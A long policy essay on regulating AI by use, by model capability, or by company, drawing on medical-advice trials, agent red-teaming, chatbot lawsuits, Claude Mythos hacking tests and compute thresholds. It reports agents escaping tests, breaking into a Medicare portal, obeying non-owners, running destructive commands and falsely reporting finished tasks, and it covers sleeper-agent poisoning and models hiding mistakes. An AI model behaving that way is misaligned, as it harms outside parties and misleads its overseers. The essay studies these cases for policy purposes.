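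Resilience also has drawbacks. The 2024 essay concedes that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society, and that no legal tool makes developers pay their share. The 2026 essay adds that resilience needs many public bodies to work together, which the American federal government is not known for doing well. A legislator who expects poor coordination to continue has some reason to prefer a rule that applies to only a few developers, even if a better-run government would choose differently.

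Kapoor and Narayanan changed some of their views after agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and AISI. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they say they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how quickly models could get better at hacking because they had underplayed how unevenly AI abilities improve.

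The first of these concessions matters most for anyone who wants to regulate products. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect further spending on controlling agents to achieve more than further spending on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defences, of which resilience is the most neglected. This view is fairly close to O'Keefe's.

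### A trial of medical advice

The best experimental evidence concerns medical advice. The 2024 essay had excluded this area from its argument, saying that studying the model makes sense where people rely too much on flawed advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that studying the model alone can be badly misleading even for medical advice.

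Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the fourth used whatever its members would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

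When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the fourth group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming a condition.

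The conversations show where the information went missing:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant gives one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss happened partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's opening message was incomplete, and the missing symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

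The second loss happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Participants included at most about half of these conditions in their answers. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The models' ranking also changed in conversation. Command R+, the weakest when tested alone, mentioned relevant conditions most often, although the margins of error overlap.

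Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while the people using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another language model, but the simulated results were better than the real participants' results and only weakly related to them.

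The participants were healthy people imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the advice more seriously. The models were old by the time the results appeared, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. The gap was much smaller for choosing a response than for naming conditions, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

The trial leaves open whether the problem should be fixed in the model or in the service built around it. A developer could train its model to ask about missing symptoms before it answers, and all hundred of the imaginary symptom-advice services would benefit. Or each service could have users fill in a short questionnaire before they use the same model. Either approach might work, but only a test with real people would show whether it did.

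### Changing the system around the same model

Bean and colleagues kept each model the same and varied whether it gave the final answer directly or through a person. Researchers can also keep the model the same and vary its instructions or permissions. In AISI's replay, for example, an instruction not to attack stopped Mythos 5 in most samples.

Written instructions are not always so effective. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers that make claims about what system prompts and similar instructions can do. Some report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe outputs. Others find that models follow values their developers built in, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines. The review sorts claims rather than measuring an average effect, but the contradictions justify its warning about a "false sense of control". A regulator who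 reads a deployer's instructions learns what the deployer wanted, which may differ from what the system does.

Permissions are more dependable because they work however the model behaves. A coding agent without the password to a database can't delete it, whatever its instructions.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when agents have very loose permissions. They set up six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access on their own virtual machines, and they could rewrite their own operating instructions. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

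They often succeeded. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. Some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agent, trying to protect a secret, disabled its whole email program because it had no tool for deleting an email, and it did not properly check that the secret was gone. Other attempts failed. For example, an agent refused to help forge an email.

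Loose permissions made many of these failures possible, since an agent without a command line cannot run a destructive command. But Shapira and colleagues' study was exploratory and did not repeat the attacks with tighter permissions, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often, or how much each permission contributed. They also suspect a limitation in the agents themselves, which could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner.

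Even better experiments could not divide the blame between the model and its permissions in percentages, because their effects multiply. An agent does outsiders no harm unless it both tries to attack them and has a way to reach them. Which factor seemed to matter most in a study would depend on how much the models and the permissions in it differed. A regulator can more usefully ask which of the two somebody can change easily and check afterwards. For an agent's access to outside systems, that will usually be the permission.

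### Chatbots in court

American lawsuits over chatbots also focus on the finished product. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she challenged the app's design, including its failure to confirm users' ages and its use of characters that presented themselves as real people.

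In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A missing age check is clearly a defect under this distinction. A character's reply to a distressed teenager is harder to classify, because it is both an expression and a result of how the company built the system.

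The judge also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because Garcia said Google had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A lawsuit about a product can therefore reach a supplier further up the supply chain. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted in suicides or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

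The claim about children fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument well. A model can only estimate a user's age from what the user writes, but the company that runs the app can check it and decide what a fourteen-year-old may do there. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to users under 18 in late 2025, and it didn't have to change the model to do so.

The claim about delusions supports this case less well. A chatbot may go along with a delusion because the model's developer trained it to be agreeable, and other companies' products built on that model then have the same fault, so "design" in these lawsuits includes the design of the model. The suits are good evidence that courts can examine a whole product without deciding what a language model is. But they are little help in judging whether the training or the app did more of the damage until a court hears the evidence on causes.

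### Three layers of evaluation

If harm depends on the setting, somebody has to test for it there. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to organise such tests in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They divide evaluation into three layers: the capability of the system by itself, its interaction with people, and its impact on the wider systems around it, such as the economy or public institutions. For the symptom-advice service, the layers might look like this:

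| Layer | What to find out | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model names the right condition from a full description | Doctors score its answers |
| Human interaction | Whether people using the service choose the right care | A randomised trial |
| Systemic impact | Whether emergency departments become more or less crowded | Hospital records before and after the launch |

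Weidinger and colleagues found that most existing safety tests covered only the first layer. They still include that layer, because a model that doesn't know the signs of a heart attack will not help anyone recognise one. They give developers the main responsibility for it, while the companies that build applications are better placed to test how people use them, and public bodies are better placed to study the effects on society.

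Results from one layer can be a poor guide to results at the next, as the medical trial showed. The 2025 essay describes the same problem with an older and simpler AI system, which the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system appeared highly accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who had already noticed the sepsis.

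The three layers are mainly about safety, but a hospital choosing a system has to consider more. *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) proposes a longer checklist that adds cost, speed, privacy and whether users can trace a claim to its source. Slow answers, for instance, could make an accurate model useless in an emergency department. Nobody has yet shown that systems scoring well on the checklist do better in practice.

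The third layer is the hardest to measure. If emergency departments became busier after the symptom service launched, the cause might be a bad winter. A regulator could check by introducing the service in some regions before others and comparing them, but only if the company had not already released it everywhere.

### Open-ended purposes

A use-level rule depends on identifying what a system is used for, and a general chatbot has hundreds of uses. People ask ChatGPT to fix code, explain a chest pain and keep them company, all in the same window. Its developer can truthfully say it does not sell a medical service or a companion.

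Lawmakers can respond by looking at how people use a product. A company that finds many of its users asking about symptoms could owe them the same warnings as a dedicated health service, however it advertises itself. This is less burdensome than it sounds, because the company with the most open-ended product is often the model's developer, which runs the chatbot itself and can study how people use it.

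Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out another problem, which is that categories of use can be too broad. A law that labels all of insurance "high-risk" covers software that only reads scanned forms as well as software that rejects claims. It would be better to regulate the rejection of claims. Even then, the developer of an open-weight model may never learn what people do with it after downloading it. A rule about use can still bind whoever runs the model, if the authorities can find them.

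### What deployers know

A deployer may be responsible for a system it only partly understands, and Neumann and colleagues add that the deployer may not see all the instructions its model receives. A small company that offers symptom advice also cannot afford a trial with 1,298 people.

The 2025 essay replies that the developer of a general-purpose model is in a worse position, because it cannot know all the settings in which others will use it. This is right about settings, but the developer is best placed to discover the model's weaknesses. Deployers need the developer's test results and a warning when the model changes, so rules on use work properly only if some rules also require model developers to provide these. Narayanan and Kapoor accept transparency duties, and deployers' need for this information seems a good reason for them.

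Deployers could also share the cost of testing. A health regulator might run one large trial of a typical service built on a popular model, and ask each company only for a smaller test of what its own service does differently.

### Rules that arrive late

The objection about timing is harder to answer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be serious, partly because of existing safety rules, which would give regulators time. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues instead that advanced AI would spread quickly.

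Past experience with regulating new technology is mixed. With self-driving cars, American regulators used fairly light rules and the threat of taking away a company's licence. Cruise, one of the more aggressive companies, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo. With social media, regulators were slow, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the products caused. The 2025 essay attributes the difference partly to how easily people can trace a harm to a product. A car crash leaves a wreck and a log, but the effect of a companion app on a lonely teenager is much more like that of social media, so regulators who wait for clear evidence of harm could wait many years.

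Good tests also take time. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clusters of clinical officers to work with or without a language model. The trial began screening patients in April 2025, and the results appeared in June 2026. By then, a model version released on the trial's first day would typically have had about two months left before its developer retired it. A regulator could approve a product on condition that the company monitors what happens to patients, and require another expensive trial only after a large change.

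Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that malicious users can skip the slow process of trials and approvals by which organisations adopt a technology. Use-level rules against fraud or hacking still let prosecutors punish attackers later, and better-protected systems reduce the damage. The main dispute with those who want rules about dangerous capabilities is whether these measures are enough when one successful attack could kill thousands of people.

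Some harm happens before any release, as in the Medicare breach. Lawmakers can address part of this problem by redefining deployment. If a developer's duties began when it first connected an agent to the internet or to somebody else's computers, OpenAI would have had to limit and monitor its medical-spending agent from the start, even though no customer had used it. Such a rule would still regulate deployment, since it would not apply to the same model on an isolated machine.

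## The case that a model's capabilities need rules of their own

Some models might be dangerous even while their developers keep them on isolated machines, because someone could steal them or the developers could later release them. People who worry about this want some rules to apply to a model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an influential early version of this argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They said "could" because they wanted developers to take precautions before anyone knew whether a model had such abilities.

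Supporters of separate rules for model capabilities saw three problems that rules for particular industries would not solve. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Abilities such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi had appeared quite suddenly as models grew. Second, safeguards on a released model are imperfect, and users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread quickly. In 2023, Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A health regulator that supervises hospitals has no authority over a criminal who downloads a model.

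Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licences. Their case was mostly a forecast at the time, and they said that existing models did not yet appear to have the dangerous abilities that concerned them.

The argument for regulating capabilities directly is that some abilities make serious harm possible in almost any setting. A flaw in a model can reach every product built on it, and often only the developer can find or repair it. Nobody can recall a model's weights after their release. The argument now also covers models that developers use only internally, where there is no outside deployer for a regulator to supervise. On this view, a legislature that regulates only uses will respond too late to some dangers and have nobody to regulate for others.

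### What Claude Mythos could do

The strongest recent evidence concerns computer security. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar. Participants in the programme, called Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Fortune (2026).

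A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker might use, and an exploit is a program that uses it. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic's researchers asked it to write exploits for vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for Mythos Preview's restricted release.

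The new model also needed little expert help. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. The model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw would let an attacker crash machines over a network. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

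Carlini and colleagues say they did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. The abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which fits the 2023 warning about unexpected capabilities.

Anthropic was describing its own product, but a government test supports the main claim. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks; no model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten and completed a second simulation that the first version could not (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic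 Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI tested the model on simulated networks that had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but they do not show that it could break into a well-run bank.

The ability to write exploits depends less on the setting than most abilities do. An exploit is text, so a person could get one from a chat product without any tools, copy it and run it elsewhere. By contrast, whether an answer about paracetamol is safe depends on who is asking, and an agent can delete a database only if someone has given it permission.

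The setting still matters because a software company needs to see a working exploit to know how serious a flaw is. Narayanan and Kapoor's point that the text of a phishing email does not reveal its purpose applies here too. Anthropic dealt with this by choosing its customers. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) admits that the company had not yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough for general release.

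A week later, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, as described in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic removed some of those safeguards from Mythos 5, which it calls "the same underlying model", and released it to a small group of defenders.

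Anthropic restricted the model because of its abilities, but most of the restrictions concerned users and filters. This supports using a model's abilities to decide when a developer's duties begin. It gives less support to the idea that developers should deal with the danger inside the model.

Anthropic made the April decision itself, and another company might have decided differently. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If governments are going to stop releases anyway, developers have good reason to want a published rule for when they will do so.

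### Flaws that travel with the model

A developer can also train a harmful tendency into a model without knowing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulating uses makes little sense if a model might deceive its users. The tendency would have come from the developer's training, and users usually could not detect it.

They also mention "sleeper agent" attacks, in which someone plants text in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a particular event occurs. If this happened to the model behind the hundred imaginary symptom-advice services, each company could test its own service carefully and find nothing. Even a company that noticed the problem could not retrain a closed model.

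Developers can also change a model's abilities in ways their customers cannot. According to ITPro, Anthropic reduced the hacking abilities of another model, Opus 4.7, after seeing what Mythos could do. A company that rents Opus 4.7 can block questions about hacking but can't remove the skill from the model.

There is less evidence that a model's harmful tendencies follow it from one product to another than that its abilities do. In the most useful comparison, which AISI made after the July incident, a model's training evidently affected how often it attacked outsiders. But every scenario was a security puzzle, so the results are little help in predicting how the same models would behave in a companion app. A plain instruction also stopped Mythos 5 in most samples, so a deployer can influence a tendency it did not create. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves described the evidence on deceptive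 models in 2025 as preliminary and contested.

A regulator could test for this directly by putting one model into several realistic products and counting how often it does something harmful, such as hiding a mistake. Imagine these results:

| | Symptom-advice service | Coding agent | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A hides a mistake | 9% of runs | 11% of runs | 10% of runs |
| Model B hides a mistake | 1% of runs | 27% of runs | 2% of runs |

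Model A's developer should probably fix the problem, since it hardly varies with the product. For Model B, the coding agent's instructions and tools would be the first things to examine. A model-level rule against hiding mistakes would suit Model A much better than Model B.

### Releases that nobody can reverse, and models that nobody releases

The developer of a closed model can quickly correct or withdraw it, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even if its developer publishes a better version. Misusing a model also costs far less than making one. In 2023 Stanford researchers used answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. They took their version offline over concerns about cost and safety, but the code for making it stayed public.

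This is a strong reason to test a model before releasing its weights, because a mistake would be permanent, but it is a weaker reason for a lasting ban. Anderljung and colleagues regarded open release as an important public good, and compared delaying it to security researchers keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. That is not very different from Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restrictions gain a few months at most.

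Developers could also keep dangerous material out of the training data. An essay on AI risk from the Knight First Amendment Institute cites AISI research suggesting that this can work well against certain harms from open-weight models. Filtering seems more promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen, than for hacking. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvements in coding, so its developer had no obvious set of documents to leave out.

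Models that developers use internally pose a different problem for regulators. OpenAI had not released the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, though a rule that applied once an agent connected to the internet would have covered it. But such a rule might miss the examples Ball and Ramakrishnan give, in which a developer might use a badly flawed model to help train its successors or to guard its own security systems. Neither job necessarily involves a customer or an outside network. If the flaw passed to the next model before there was any product, it would still affect every later customer.

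A developer using its own model to train other models seems the hardest case for a law that regulates only uses. A legislator could list "training other models" as a regulated use, but the developer would be the only user, and the rule would be very close to one that regulates the model itself.

### Counting operations

A model-level rule needs a trigger, some fact that tells a developer when its duties begin. The commonest trigger is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training the model. For a language model,

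training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations in training per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

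This model is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU's AI Act. If the developer stopped training at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, but the model would probably be almost as capable. A company near the threshold therefore has a reason to stop early. That matters little unless the duty is much more expensive than filling in a form.

Developers can also get a more capable model without crossing the threshold in several ways. One is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, a developer could use a trillion-parameter model, well over the threshold, to write two trillion tokens of training text. Generating each token takes only about two operations per parameter, so this step takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer could then train a 30-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the new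 text, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. Even if the regulator counts both steps, the total is only 5.8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

A second way is to use more computing power when running the model. In AISI's simulated attacks, models got further as AISI allowed them more tokens, up to 100 million per attempt. For the model with 100 billion parameters, generating that many tokens would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 600,000th of the number used to train it. The training total would be the same whether an attacker used one million tokens or a hundred million.

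Algorithms also improve. If developers halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, then after three years 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations would be enough to train a model as capable as one that had needed 10²⁵. The threshold would then miss newer models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

The fullest critique of such thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who had contributed to the 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Hooker observes that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than another number. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Safety training can make a model much less dangerous without noticeably changing its compute total. The United States set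 a threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models, and a model that did not seem decidedly riskier than its predecessors soon exceeded it sixfold.

Hooker would replace a fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentage of each year's models, and would combine compute with other measures in an index of risk. A moving threshold would keep up with the technology. But it would cover the same share of models whether all of them were harmless or all were dangerous, and a developer might not know until later in the year whether its model was covered.

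Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that training compute is a very crude measure of risk, but defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Developers' obligations would then depend on tests of those models. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing any secrets. Companies that run expensive training can also usually afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chips for a training run cost about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for 10²⁶, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

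A later test can clear any harmless models that a threshold catches, which is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds are too broad. Thresholds also suit light duties such as registration. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register large models has almost no downside compared with doing nothing. The number of registrations should also be manageable. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028.

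Heim and Koessler's defence is less convincing for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody has to test those further. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at coding than many larger ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was the threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed later that month.

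One of Heim and Koessler's assumptions is also out of date. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10–20% for the later stages, with many observers expecting more. Regulators can count those stages too, but they would then have to decide how to treat failed runs, discarded experiments and text written by other models.

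### Triggers based on tests and on companies

A legislature could instead make duties depend on what a model does in a test. For instance, a developer might have to restrict access to any model that takes over AISI's simulated network in at least half of its attempts. Such a rule would be closer to what people are worried about, and a small distilled model would not be exempt just because it was cheap to train.

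However, test results can be imprecise. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. That result doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below a limit of 50%. More attempts would narrow the range, but the result would still depend on how many tokens the tester allowed and how well they set up the model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two further objections. Dangerous properties may appear during training, before there is a finished model to test. And if a bad result brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one, although the public relies heavily on them to find such properties. A government institute could run the tests itself, but then the law would have to specify which developers must hand over their models. Compute can be used to identify those developers, and Heim and Koessler recommend roughly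 this combination of compute and testing.

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base regulation on the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They expect frontier developers to change much more slowly than frontier models. The law could also address dangers that don't come from any single model, such as careless handling of an important algorithm, a disloyal employee, or a hundred small models working together.

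The three triggers have different weaknesses:

| | Training compute | Test results | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a regulator can know | Before training | After training | Before or during the year |
| What it tends to miss | Small distilled models; extra computing during use | Abilities that nobody tested for | Small companies, including those that modify other companies' models |
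| How a developer might avoid it | Stop just below the number | Test less thoroughly | Divide the company or relabel its spending |
| Duties it suits best | Registration and early tests | Limits on access and release | Security, internal use and staff vetting |

One advantage of the $1 billion trigger is that it would exempt startups, but it would also exempt a small company that fine-tuned a downloaded model for hacking. A compute threshold might miss the same company unless it counted the original training too, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Of the three triggers, only test results would reliably catch the company, provided that somebody knew the model existed.

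Rules on companies could also cost less than rules on use. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans and similar opportunities. Read literally, the bill might have required a business that advertised a job on social media to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad. This is a good objection to the bill but a weaker one to use-level rules in general, because a legislature could have covered only the hiring decision.

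A company trigger determines only who must comply, so the requirements themselves still have to be written. Some recent proposals would leave much of the detail to the industry, under government supervision. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation that binds all frontier developers and enforces its rules directly, subject to appeals. The Cato Institute points to FINRA, which oversees American securities firms in this way. The industry's expertise would help with tests that quickly become outdated, but critics worry that the largest developers would write rules to suit themselves.

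### Where to intervene against four risks

The Knight Institute essay offers a way to choose between model-level rules and other measures. It finds many of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticisms compelling, but it aims to organise the debate rather than settle it. It argues that policymakers should start with a harm, map the people, organisations and technology that together produce it, and look for the places where intervention would reduce it most. It objects to starting with a worrying ability and imagining how it might lead to harm.

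The next step is to decide who should act in each place. The essay takes four criteria from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and the capacity to do the job. A developer usually has the capacity and much of the expertise, but it is not independent.

The essay's worked example is the sharing of intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes. Companies that assemble datasets can remove such images before developers use them. Model developers can block new fakes, and websites can take down the images people post. Organisations trusted by victims can help all three recognise the images. No single participant could do all of this well.

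Applying the same method to four risks of language models gives quite different answers:

| Harm | Most useful places to intervene | Who would act | Value of a capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Access to the model, and the vulnerable software | Developers, government testers, software makers and their customers | High |
| Medical misadvice | The service and how people use it | Deployers and health regulators | Low |
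| Emotional dependence | The design of the app, and the model's manner | Deployers, developers and child-protection bodies | Very low |
| Correlated failure | The market as a whole | A regulator with reports from many companies | Low, unless it also counts users |

A cyberattack might leave a hospital unable to open its patient records. The attacker needs an exploit and a hospital whose software still has the flaw it targets. The model's developer can make exploits harder to get, which protects every hospital at once but only for a limited time. The software's maker can repair the flaw and the hospital can install the repair, but the repair also shows attackers where to look. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, note that much real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that many people have not yet patched.

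These measures depend on one another, because a law that delayed risky models without helping anyone repair software would waste much of the delay. By June, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. If other developers needed a year to catch up, software makers would have to fix more than 800 flaws a month to repair them all in time.

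For medical advice, a capability trigger can target the wrong models, because it singles out the most capable ones when a weaker model may be more likely to miss a heart attack. The trial by Bean and colleagues also suggests that a model's high score would not show that a service was safe, so the deployer's tests with real people matter more. The developer should still publish its own test results and give notice of changes for any model it sells for medical use, whatever its size.

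Emotional dependence has even less to do with advanced abilities, since a fairly simple model can be an engaging companion. It depends more on whether the app admits children, remembers months of personal conversations and is designed to keep people talking late at night, all of which the deployer controls. Developers also have some responsibility, because they decide how agreeable a model is and because their safety training can become less effective in very long conversations. The Knight essay compares this to the car industry, where manufacturers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles even if the contract forbids it. Companies that sell companion apps, and the developers that supply their models, could likewise be expected to test for the long, intense conversations that some users will have.

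Responsibility for correlated failure is hard to assign to any one company, so the main remedies are continuity duties such as incident reporting, staged releases and tested fallbacks. The number of people who rely on a model is a better trigger for these duties than the number of operations used to train it. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the two to cover the most widely used models, and EU law already sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users for the largest online platforms. For language models, however, the regulator would have to count users across every product built on the same model, a count that no single deployer could make.

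## How current laws combine model, use and company rules

No major jurisdiction relies on a single trigger. The EU regulates some AI systems by their purpose and general-purpose models by their abilities. California combines training compute with company revenue, while China regulates services that companies offer to the public. Parts of these laws have not yet taken effect:

| Law | Position in early December 2026 | What triggers its duties |
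|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Enacted, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Use |
| EU AI Act, transparency | In force since August 2026 | What the system does, such as talking to people |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Model and company |
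| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, but applies from January 2027 | Model and company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Model and company |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Offering a service to the public |

### Europe's rules on uses

The AI Act's best-known rules depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its supplier describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on the Act's list, which includes ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs outside safety certification, such as a medical device.

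The supplier of a high-risk system, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and design it so that people can oversee and stop it. An organisation that uses the system, called the "deployer", must follow the instructions and assign competent people to supervise it. The imaginary symptom-advice company builds its own system around somebody else's model, so it is a provider under EU law. A clinic that used the service with its patients would be the deployer.

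The Act exempts most systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. It therefore covers software that sets health insurance premiums but normally not software that reads an insurer's forms. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about broad categories.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Europe therefore began enforcing its rules on models before its main rules on uses, although the Act is known for regulating uses.

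Some rules about systems and uses already apply. The Act has banned certain practices since February 2025, such as exploiting a child's vulnerability in a way that causes significant harm. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are talking to an AI and to label deepfakes. Generated content must carry a machine-readable mark, though suppliers of older systems had until 2 December to add it. On that day, the EU also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

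### Europe's rules on models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, and it has two levels of duty.

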